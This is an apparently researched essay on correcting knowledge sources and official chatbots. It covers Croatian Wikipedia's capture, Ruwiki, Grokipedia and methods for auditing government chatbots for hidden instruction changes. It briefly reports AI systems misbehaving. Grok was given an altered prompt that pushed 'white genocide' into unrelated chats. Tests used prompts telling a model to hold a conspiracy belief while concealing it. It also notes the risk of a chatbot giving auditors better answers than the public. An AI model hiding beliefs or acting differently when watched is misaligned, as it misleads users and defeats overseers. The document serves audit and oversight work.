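In June 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment of the affair by an anonymous outside expert. The expert concluded that ideologically driven users had taken control of the edition, partly because of the decision to set up separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions alongside the original Serbo-Croatian one. Speakers of these closely related languages can understand one another, and once they split by nationality, each edition lost many of the people most likely to object to its version of history.

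Kharazian and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete, because nobody captured the Serbian or Bosnian edition. They looked for differences between the editions in 15 interviews with editors and others involved. The Serbian and Croatian editions were both worth capturing, because both had many readers and covered a painful national history. But a founder of the Serbian edition offered administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and the power to appoint other administrators to anyone who stayed for two. For a time, one man was practically the only active person on Croatian Wikipedia with that power.

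The Croatian administrators agreed on decisions in private chat groups and presented them to everyone else as settled. One administrator put friends in the role that investigates fake accounts. A steward (a volunteer with powers across all editions) told Kharazian and colleagues that one of these friends later fabricated evidence to protect the administrator. The edition still had no written procedure for removing an administrator in June 2021. The Serbian edition had one, and it limited who could vote, which made the vote harder to rig with fake accounts.

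It would be natural to blame a shortage of editors, but the numbers do not support that:

| Edition | Articles | Active editors in a typical month | Articles per active editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 1,200 |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 2,000 |
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 2,100 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 11,400 |

*Articles and editors from Kharazian and colleagues, with editors averaged since 2016; the last column divides one by the other*

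Croatian Wikipedia had the most editors for its size, but it lacked editors who could disagree with the administrators and stay. The interviews cover too few cases to establish whether open appointments or written rules mattered more.

Some dissenters moved to the Serbo-Croatian edition, which one interviewee called a place for "outcasts". They could write freely there, but search engines favoured the national editions, and another interviewee thought the Serbo-Croatian one was practically invisible to Croatian readers. The dissenters who moved preserved a better account of the past but did not correct the one that most people read.

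The Foundation did little to end the capture. It began planning the assessment when volunteers were already deciding on the ban, and its head of trust and safety told Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks. The expert recommended that the Croatian edition choose its administrators jointly with its sister editions, and explore merging with them again. Either change would bring back people with a different view of the same history.

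### Editions with a handful of editors

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and many are far smaller than the Croatian one. A steward told Kharazian and colleagues that when a project consists of two or three people who know each other well, they don't feel the need for rules on removing administrators. Mistakes are also likely to last much longer when so few people are checking.

Editors of Azerbaijani Wikipedia documented abuses much like those on Croatian Wikipedia, including blocks on critics, decisions made in private chats and revisionist articles about the Armenian genocide. The case closed in 2019 with the removal of one administrator, and a steward acknowledged that the underlying problems remained. Even on English Wikipedia, an article that few people visit may have nobody watching it.

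This matters to governments considering an official chatbot in a small language, because readers may find little independent text to compare with its answers.

### Hoaxes and politically mixed groups

Large editions have a better record. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Kumar, West and Leskovec in which editors caught many hoax articles quickly, before the articles had much effect. That is encouraging for detecting invented people and battles, but researchers can study only the hoaxes that somebody eventually caught. Slanted wording is harder to catch than a hoax because each sentence may have a source.

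Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues asked in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017; final version 2019) whether political disagreement helps or harms an article. They estimated each editor's politics on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much text the editor had added to articles on American conservatism and on American liberalism. They measured a group's polarisation as the variance of its members' scores, and rated article quality with Wikimedia software that sorts articles into six classes, from "stub" to "featured article". The final study covered more than 600,000 contributors and 232,000 pages, according to UChicago News' *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*.

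More polarised groups of editors produced better articles, even after Shi and colleagues allowed for article length and the numbers of edits and editors. The relationship was strongest for political articles and weaker for social issues and science. On political articles, one extra unit of polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher quality class by almost 19, but one unit is the difference between a group whose members all have the same score and a group split evenly between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and a difference in polarisation of that size goes with odds about 12 per cent higher.

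The result also has ordinary weaknesses. In a small survey, the politics score correlated only moderately (0.35) with the party that editors identified with. The software grades an article's text without checking whether its claims are true. And good articles may attract editors from both sides, rather than being good because editors from both sides worked on them.

The talk pages make the causal explanation more plausible. Polarised groups argued at greater length but with fewer hostile outbursts, and they appealed more often to written policies, especially the neutrality policy. An editor of Serbian Wikipedia gave Kharazian and colleagues a similar account, describing a community split about "50-50" between liberals and right-wingers. Community Notes applies the same idea by requiring agreement between raters who usually disagree. An official chatbot whose reviewers all work for one ministry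 would have no one to argue the opposing view.

### Ruwiki, a copy that follows Russian law

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy the whole encyclopedia and change the copy. In June 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Ruwiki, a copy of Russian Wikipedia. Ruwiki's editors then changed it to conform to Russian law. Trokhymovych and colleagues compared about 1.9 million Ruwiki articles with the originals that summer.

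Ruwiki's editors changed only 1.75 per cent of the articles, and almost half of those changes did not touch the text. Somebody who checked 20 articles at random would have had a 70 per cent chance of finding no changes. But the changed articles attracted 14.2 per cent of the page views on Russian Wikipedia, and the editors altered 77.5 per cent of the articles linked to both Ukraine and Russia.

About 44 per cent of the changes concerned the war. Editors listed occupied Ukrainian towns as part of Russia, removed words such as "invasion" and trimmed the reasons for sanctions. They often added links to Russian government sites and removed links to Ukrainian ones. Other changes were routine, such as new labels on pages about medicines. The editors worked mostly during office hours, which suggests they were paid staff, although volunteers on Russian Wikipedia may also live in more time zones.

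Ruwiki uses the same software as Wikipedia and still showed page histories, so Trokhymovych and colleagues could trace the changes. But a visible history does little for a reader who wants the word "invasion" back, because she objects to the site's purpose. Her best recourse is the original Wikipedia, as long as she can reach it. Medeyko plans to use Ruwiki to train language models, and a chatbot trained on the text would not show her which sentences had changed.

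### What Grokipedia changed

Grokipedia also began as a copy. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. The Grok language model had adapted or written its articles. Within days, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of the 885,279 articles for *What did Elon change?*. About 56 per cent carried a notice that they came from Wikipedia, and many of the others closely resembled it.

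Grokipedia's sources were weaker. Among articles without the notice, 11.7 per cent cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.9 per cent of the matching Wikipedia articles. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia's commercial arm, and a list by Wikipedia's editors favours Wikipedia. But Grokipedia's sources also scored lower on independent ratings of websites. Mehdizadeh and colleagues examined 1,000 heavily edited topics in September 2026 and found that Grokipedia still relied less than Wikipedia on journalism and academic work, and more on user posts and reports from campaign groups and think tanks.

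Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the Wikipedia and Grokipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians further left and the most conservative ones further right, rather than showing a bias towards one party. For nine in ten Republicans, the Grokipedia version read as if a more conservative author had written it, but this was true for only about half of Democrats. The comparison cannot show which encyclopedia describes the politicians more accurately.

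Some of Grokipedia's errors are plain. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), the journalist who created PolitiFact, counted 32 mistakes in his 5,600-word Grokipedia biography, which is labelled "fact-checked by Grok". A second article had merged him with a baseball player of the same name. Grokipedia's entry on the researcher Renée DiResta repeated a false story that her team had censored 22 million tweets, as she recounts in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. Wikipedia's 700-word article about Adair contained no errors, although he complains that it leaves out all criticism of his work. He thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI to find material they have missed.

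### Five months without a correction

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia directly. They submit suggestions through a form, and a language model decides whether to accept each one and explains why, according to *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026). At first, most decisions came within minutes, ThePrint reports. An accepted correction on Grokipedia could therefore appear sooner than one that Wikipedia's editors debated for a month.

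Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested edits around 24 April 2026. xAI did not tell readers, and DiResta and Robertson (2026) revealed the halt in August in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April*. They tested the site by suggesting an undisputed fact, SpaceX's stock market listing on 12 June. Other users had suggested the same addition, some of them the day after the listing, and all the suggestions were still waiting. By then 13,002 suggestions were waiting across the site, according to PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24 leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck*. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September.

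Readers who noticed a mistake during those months had no way to get it corrected. The halt may have been an accident or a matter of priorities, with no political motive. Two automated accounts had been submitting 57.8 per cent of the edit requests, and they stopped before the reviews did. Wikipedia also uses a lot of automation, and bots were already making about 16 per cent of English Wikipedia's edits in 2009. But if its bots stopped, people could still edit without anyone's permission.

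Grokipedia may have helped Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, in which pages with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more views and more human editing. Editing increased more where the two articles differed more. A second source seems to prompt people to check the first, even when the second is less reliable.

### Pressure from governments and from AI

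Musk is not alone in thinking Wikipedia is too liberal. In August 2025, US House Republicans James Comer and Nancy Mace wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation as part of an inquiry into bias. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025), which is hostile to the inquiry, describes the letter as an attempt to expose editors' identities. The accusation of bias deserves an answer, and researchers can test it with public data. But many volunteers write about powerful people under pseudonyms, and some would presumably stop if a government could learn who they were.

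In June 2026, Wikipedia blocked its co-founder Larry Sanger, who had been campaigning for reforms against bias, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026). The block gave critics another argument. The Croatian case is a good reason to look closely whenever editors block a critic of their own edition, and to read the discussion before assuming they were silencing the critic.

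European law puts subtler pressure on Wikipedia. *Policies and risk mitigation measures on election disinformation by Wikipedia* points out that it is the only non-profit, community-governed site among the very large platforms that the EU's Digital Services Act regulates most strictly. The act makes a platform's provider responsible for reducing risks such as election disinformation. Wikipedia's provider is the Foundation, which does not write the articles. The easiest way for it to satisfy a regulator would be to take more control over them. That might have shortened the Croatian affair, but it would also give governments a single organisation to pressure.

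Chatbots make it easy to produce articles that look well sourced but are not. Since August 2025, administrators of English Wikipedia have therefore been able to delete pages with obvious signs of unreviewed AI text, such as invented references, without the usual discussion. Adair reports that editors are still debating how and when to use AI themselves. Wikipedia's rules on sources already cover much of the problem, because editors must be able to support any sentence they add, regardless of who or what drafted it.

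Gildersleve (2025) argues in *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia* that AI tools use Wikipedia's content and take its audience. The Wikimedia Foundation said in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year. People who read Wikipedia's facts in a chatbot's answer don't see the "edit" button, so Wikipedia may recruit fewer new editors. This is the feedback in the knowledge-collapse model, although fewer visits need not mean fewer editors, since most readers never edit. An official chatbot that answered from Wikipedia without linking to it would reduce visits further.

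### Which features an official chatbot could copy

A government could copy many of Wikipedia's procedures. It could keep a public history of its chatbot's instructions and source pages, so that people would not have to reconstruct a change from screenshots, as they did with America.gov. The operator could post error reports and its replies on a public page where other users could add evidence. It could also publish its rules on which sources count. It could learn from Croatian Wikipedia and write down, before any scandal, how outsiders can remove the people who judge error reports.

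A government would find it much harder to copy the volunteers' independence. Wikipedia's editors do not owe their jobs to the subject of an article, and they can leave with a copy of the entire text, so the Foundation has to keep them reasonably content. Officials who run a government chatbot can resign, and they could start a rival if the government licensed its pages and software freely, but the rival would not have the government's name or its visitors. The Serbo-Croatian edition of Wikipedia had the same trouble attracting readers.

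Citizens would also have less reason to volunteer. Many people enjoy improving a Wikipedia article and feel that it belongs to them as much as to anyone. Few would correct a ministry's chatbot for free, so a government that wanted the same scrutiny would probably have to pay people for it and accept that they would sometimes embarrass it.

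## Ways to keep an official AI system correctable

Anyone who reviews an official chatbot needs a standard for judging its answers. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which started much of the debate, proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as such.

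The standard applies to what a system says, regardless of what it believes. Evans and colleagues also considered requiring honesty, meaning that a system never contradicts its own beliefs. They decided honesty was not enough because nobody can reliably tell what an AI system believes, and because training under such a rule could reward a system for believing convenient falsehoods. On disputed questions, they would let a system say almost anything with suitable caveats. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

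The standard has two gaps when applied to an official chatbot. It almost never requires a system to answer, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss an election complies with it. Negligence also depends on what other AI systems of the time could have recognised, so a mistake that they all make may not count. Evans and colleagues suggest that users can expose misleading omissions by asking follow-up questions, such as whether an independent investigator would call the answer misleading, but this helps only users who already suspect a problem.

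### Who judges the system

Evans and colleagues proposed two kinds of judges. Certifiers would have full access to a system and test it before release, which helps people notice errors early. They would have to make sure that the operator released the system they had tested. Adjudicators would rule on statements that people challenged after release, which protects the acceptance step. They would need a record of each statement and its context, so a chatbot that doesn't store conversations would have to let users save a verifiable copy of an answer.

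Evans and colleagues warn that such bodies could be captured. Politicians might appoint sympathetic judges, whose early rulings would then guide later ones. The body might also rely on AI systems it had previously approved as truthful, which could keep a bad ruling in place for years. Evans and colleagues wanted rulings to be provisional and based on evidence, with little weight on precedent. They would treat it as a warning sign if there were an opinion that a system could not express even with caveats.

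One of their examples is a health agency that wanted its AI to tell people in mid-2020 that Covid-19 was airborne. The agency would have found the standard harder to meet than a car maker quoting fuel consumption would. An adjudicator that deferred to the World Health Organization would have ruled against the agency's claim, even though it was true.

Evans and colleagues thought that several judging bodies would be harder for anyone to control completely, but that someone would be more likely to capture at least one. Suppose there are five bodies, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of capture. There is a 41 per cent chance that at least one is captured, but less than a 1 per cent chance that a majority are. Several bodies are therefore much safer than one if a ruling needs a majority, but much more dangerous if any single body can ban a statement. Evans and colleagues also suggested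 decentralised judging modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets.

The 2025 US order on "woke" AI created no independent judges of this kind. *Truthful AI* also proposes that outside organisations test systems already in use and publish the results, and researchers have made more progress on this idea.

### Published instructions and dated changes

An operator could publish its chatbot's system prompt, its list of sources and the name of the model, and record every change with a date and a reason. This would help people notice when an answer changed and make it harder for officials to deny the change. With such a record, America.gov's unexplained reversals, which The Straits Times and Lotz reported, would have taken minutes to investigate.

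Some companies already publish their prompts, but a published prompt does not always explain a change in a chatbot's behaviour. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations from three companies to score 40 actions by recent US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms, twice a day for 30 days. On five days in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores. The share of actions it scored as having no lasting effect rose from at most 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 14 per cent, and its confidence fell by about half a point on a five-point scale. The shift ended on the day Anthropic released the next version. Anthropic had published only one version of the Opus 5 prompt, dated 24 July, and Vasilyev could not find the cause of the shift.

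Vasilyev also found a lasting change in Mistral's chatbot after the company moved his account to a new interface. The chatbot's comments became three to four times longer, and its confidence fell by about a point. A user would have noticed little more than a renamed option on the screen.

Such changes appear to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes more than four months of hourly checks on 189 language model access points run by ten providers. The researchers recorded each model's probabilities for possible next words, which reveal small changes cheaply, and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, the providers Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. A public chatbot usually shows only its text, not these probabilities, so outsiders would need the operator's help to use this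 method.

A change record therefore has to cover the model, the search settings and the filters as well as the prompt. The operator could still leave something out. xAI now publishes Grok's prompts, but it never released the altered prompt that led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025. A government could reduce this risk by automatically sending each new configuration to an outside body, such as the national archive. Operators can reasonably object that publishing every filter would help people get around the safeguards against abuse. They could show the abuse filters to an auditor in confidence and publish the rules on political subjects.

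### A public archive of answers

Outsiders can also keep their own record by asking a chatbot the same questions every day and publishing the dated answers. This lets people notice problems even if the operator publishes nothing, and nobody has to store citizens' conversations.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, built such an archive during the 2024 US election. They wrote 573 questions, added variations such as "I am a Democrat" to make more than 12,000, and put them to 12 models almost daily from July to November. They spent $33,482 and used another $11,300 in research credits from OpenAI and Google. Archiving a government chatbot's answers would take far fewer questions, so a university or newspaper could afford to do it.

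The study separated questions whose answers should stay the same, such as a candidate's record before 2024, from questions whose answers should change with the news. If answers about the past suddenly change, the news is unlikely to be the reason. The study also included 32 questions unrelated to the election.

The archive showed several abrupt changes. One on 2 October coincided with a new version of GPT-4o. Another on 3 September affected several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Cen and colleagues could not explain it. The Perplexity model in the study also changed version that day, so the cause might have been in the researchers' own software. Archivists should therefore also log changes to their own tools, or they may blame a government for something they did themselves.

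Cen and colleagues reached most of the models through developer interfaces and tested no public chatbots, because the chatbots limited the number of questions and tailored answers to earlier conversations. An official chatbot that needs no account avoids the tailoring, and its operator could raise the question limit for archivists. But an operator that knows who the archivists are could give them better answers than everyone else. For this reason, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends test questions that look like ordinary use.

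### Telling a change from chance

An archive alone does not show whether a difference between answers is meaningful. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions that called for a list. They put each question to each chatbot 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, collecting 60,000 responses in total. When the question, chatbot and country were the same, two responses put different items first 32 per cent of the time.

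Repeating one question is of limited help in testing a chatbot. Asking eight times almost always identified the item that usually came first when it was well ahead of the others, but only about half the time when two items were close. The individual question accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how stable the answers were, while topic, chatbot and country together accounted for less than 5 per cent. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues conclude that testing whether something changed the answers requires many questions, each asked before and after.

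A statistical test can then combine the answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a method for detecting a changed system prompt from a chatbot's answers alone:

1. Ask a set of questions several times in each of two periods.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average these for each period.
3. Measure how similar the two averages are.
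4. Shuffle the answers to each question between the periods many times, and measure the similarity again after each shuffle.
5. If the real periods are less similar than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Across the experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 altered prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt had not changed. Some of the altered prompts told the model to believe a particular conspiracy theory but not to mention it. The test detected nearly all of these using only general political questions.

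The test's main weakness is that it is too sensitive. Even a spelling mistake in a system prompt can set it off, so an alarm does not show that the chatbot's position on anything has changed. Kröger and Barkett also tested only changes to prompts, not to training or retrieval. Anyone who runs the test daily will get false alarms by chance. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a balance between false alarms and missed changes, at a cost low enough for regular use.

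### A duty to answer correction requests

Detecting errors achieves little if officials can ignore the reports. Under the earlier formula, the operator's willingness to correct an error limits how much extra checkers can shorten its life. A law could require the operator to publish each correction request, answer it with reasons within, say, ten working days, and mark the chatbot's answer as disputed until the operator responds. This would protect the reporting and acceptance steps.

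Someone outside the department should hear appeals. In the Kamra case, the Bombay High Court found that being able to go to court later was not an adequate safeguard when a government unit judged claims about the government. The appeal body should therefore be able to quickly order a correction itself. It should also let the person who reported the error present evidence, as Evans and colleagues recommend for adjudicators.

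Officials could meet the deadline for answering appeals by rejecting them all, so the operator should publish how often appeals succeed. Automated accounts could flood the system with requests, as they did on Grokipedia. Grouping identical requests would help, but the operator would still have to answer each group. Auditors could test the whole process by reporting errors whose corrections are undisputed and timing how long the fixes take, much as DiResta and Robertson did with Grokipedia.

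### Several providers

A government could send citizens to several chatbots instead of one, so that disagreements reveal mistakes. *Ask Again* offers some support for this approach. When researchers asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never mentioned it. For 14 of the 200 questions, one chatbot almost always gave as its first answer an item that another never listed. A user who consulted both would have had a reason to look further.

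The chatbots Vasilyev tested agreed much more. When two configurations were asked on the same day whether a presidential action was good or bad, they disagreed in only 4.3 per cent of comparisons. Three of the five configurations were versions of Claude, but Gemini and Mistral also ranked the four administrations in the same order. Vasilyev calls the judgements robust but warns that they could still be wrong, because models trained on similar data may share errors.

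Shared mistakes limit what competition between AI systems can achieve. If two systems' mistakes are unrelated, a second system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time exposes nine in ten of the first one's mistakes. If four-fifths of the mistakes come from text that both learned from, it exposes fewer than two in ten. Buying models from several companies also doesn't help if they all retrieve the same incorrect government page. A government that wants useful disagreement has to vary the sources as well, for example by letting one provider retrieve court rulings and audit reports.

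### Service information only

Limiting an official chatbot to questions about deadlines, fees and forms would exclude most questions on which ministers have a reason to resist correcting its answers.

But citizens would lose answers such as the ones in which America.gov contradicted the president, and officials could exclude any awkward fact by calling it political. A better rule would let the chatbot report published official figures on any subject but not judge whether a politician was right about them. It could give the food price index for 2025 with a link to the statistics office, and users could compare the figure with the president's speech themselves. The operator would publish the list of excluded subjects, and the chatbot would cite the relevant rule whenever it refused to answer. Testers could then check whether the chatbot applied the rule equally to all parties.

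### Independence from ministers

Laws on official statistics offer a model for protecting the acceptance step. They typically let a professional head decide what to publish and when, without a minister's approval. Parliament could give an official chatbot's operator the same protection, along with a separate budget and a fixed term for its head, who could be dismissed only for stated reasons. The protection would have to cover the system prompt, filters and choice of sources as well as the figures.

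Such laws may not stop a determined government. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after weak jobs figures, although the post has a fixed four-year term. Independence also does not protect an institution from mistakes its own experts share, such as those WHO's advisers made about airborne spread, so an independent operator would still need to answer correction requests from outsiders.

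### Competing accounts instead of verdicts

Asmolov proposes that the system show several accounts, with verifiable facts in a separate layer from interpretations and assumptions. This would protect people's ability to notice errors, because readers of the official account would also see what its critics say. The chatbot might also stage a debate between recognisable viewpoints. Asmolov argues that such a system would be less useful to an authoritarian government than one that settles questions.

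One objection is that accepting several interpretations gives false claims equal standing, as Croatian Wikipedia did when it set deniers' death tolls for Jasenovac beside historians' figures. Asmolov replies that more than one interpretation can be acceptable without all claims being equally valid, and that the layers separate falsehoods from real disagreement.

His reply is only partly convincing, because someone still has to assign each claim to a layer. A government could protect a false claim by moving it from "verifiable" to "contested", and the chatbot's answer would still look fair. The proposal is safest for disputes about causes and meaning, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduced employment. Where records settle a question, as they do for the result of the 2020 US election, the chatbot should give the answer and then describe who disputes it.

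A ministry could also steer the system by choosing which viewpoints it includes. Asmolov warns that fixed labels such as left, centre and right could deepen divisions. He points to Polis, a tool that maps agreement and disagreement among participants, as a way to base the groupings on the public's own views. The ministry would then have less control over which views counted, though organised groups could still flood the process.

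He accepts that people often rely on mental shortcuts, which may limit how much complexity they take in. An experiment could give some people a verdict, others an unweighted list of views and others a layered answer, then measure whether they could still tell true claims from false ones. If the layered answers raised belief in false claims, an official chatbot should not use them.

### An audit of one chatbot

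Suppose a university wants to find out whether anyone is changing the instructions of a national chatbot that, like America.gov, needs no account and may store an answer for up to two hours. The auditors write 120 questions in three groups:

- 40 questions have documented answers that embarrass the present government, such as how much grocery prices rose in 2025.
- 40 matching questions concern its opponents, such as how much grocery prices rose in 2022.
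- 40 service questions concern fees, forms and deadlines.

All the political questions are about finished events, so the news should not change the answers. Each question has four wordings, including one that mentions a politician's claim and one that gives the user's political identity, because both can affect the response. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), for example, Grok 4.3 answered questions about abortion 29 per cent of the time when the user claimed to be strongly liberal and 7 per cent when the user claimed to be undecided.

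The auditors ask every question four times a day, with a different wording each time. They wait six hours between attempts so that they don't collect stored copies of earlier answers. They ask from four parts of the country and rotate the places and wordings through the time slots. *Ask Again* found that location made little difference on average but noticeably changed the answers to about one question in six on at least one chatbot. The auditors mix their questions with everyday ones and send them through ordinary connections, so that the operator cannot easily recognise the audit.

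This produces 480 responses a day. Raters who do not know when or where a response was given mark it as an answer, a refusal or an evasion, and note whether it is accurate. Software can do most of this work if people check a sample. The auditors also run Kröger and Barkett's test on the responses to catch changes in tone or emphasis that do not affect the number of refusals.

Each day the auditors compare the 160 newest responses to a group of questions with the 1,120 from the previous week. They repeatedly shuffle the responses to each question between the two periods, and raise an alarm if fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produces a rise in refusals as large as the real one. If the chatbot normally refuses 20 per cent of the questions in a group, they would expect about 32 refusals a day, and about 50 would trigger the alarm. Daily testing of one group at this threshold produces about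 one false alarm every three years, compared with about 18 a year at the usual threshold of one in twenty.

An alarm shows that something changed, and the pattern across groups suggests what:

| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Individual questions switch between answers and refusals, but each group's rate stays steady | Chance |
| All three groups change at once | A new model or a technical fault |
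| One place changes before the others | A gradual release or different routing |
| Answers change to match an edited source page | The page, not the chatbot's instructions |
| Both political groups change everywhere, but service questions do not | A new instruction or filter on politics |
| Only questions that embarrass the government change | An instruction or filter that favours the government |

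Before publishing, the auditors repeat the test with 40 reserve questions they have never asked. If the pattern recurs, they ask the operator for its change record. They can also build their own copy of the chatbot from the published model, prompt and source pages. If the live chatbot refuses questions that the copy answers, the published configuration is probably incomplete.

Auditors who use a fixed set of questions can keep comparing results after the system changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) claims this as an advantage over methods that need new questions for each version. But the operator may eventually learn the questions, so the auditors should replace a few each month and run the old and new ones side by side for a week.

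The daily test detects only changes, so it cannot find a slant that was there from the beginning. To find one, the auditors compare the two political groups with each other and check the answers against the documents. The daily test also requires answers from the previous week, which a new chatbot doesn't have. America.gov began refusing political questions within hours of its launch, so auditors would have needed access at least a week before then to collect a baseline.
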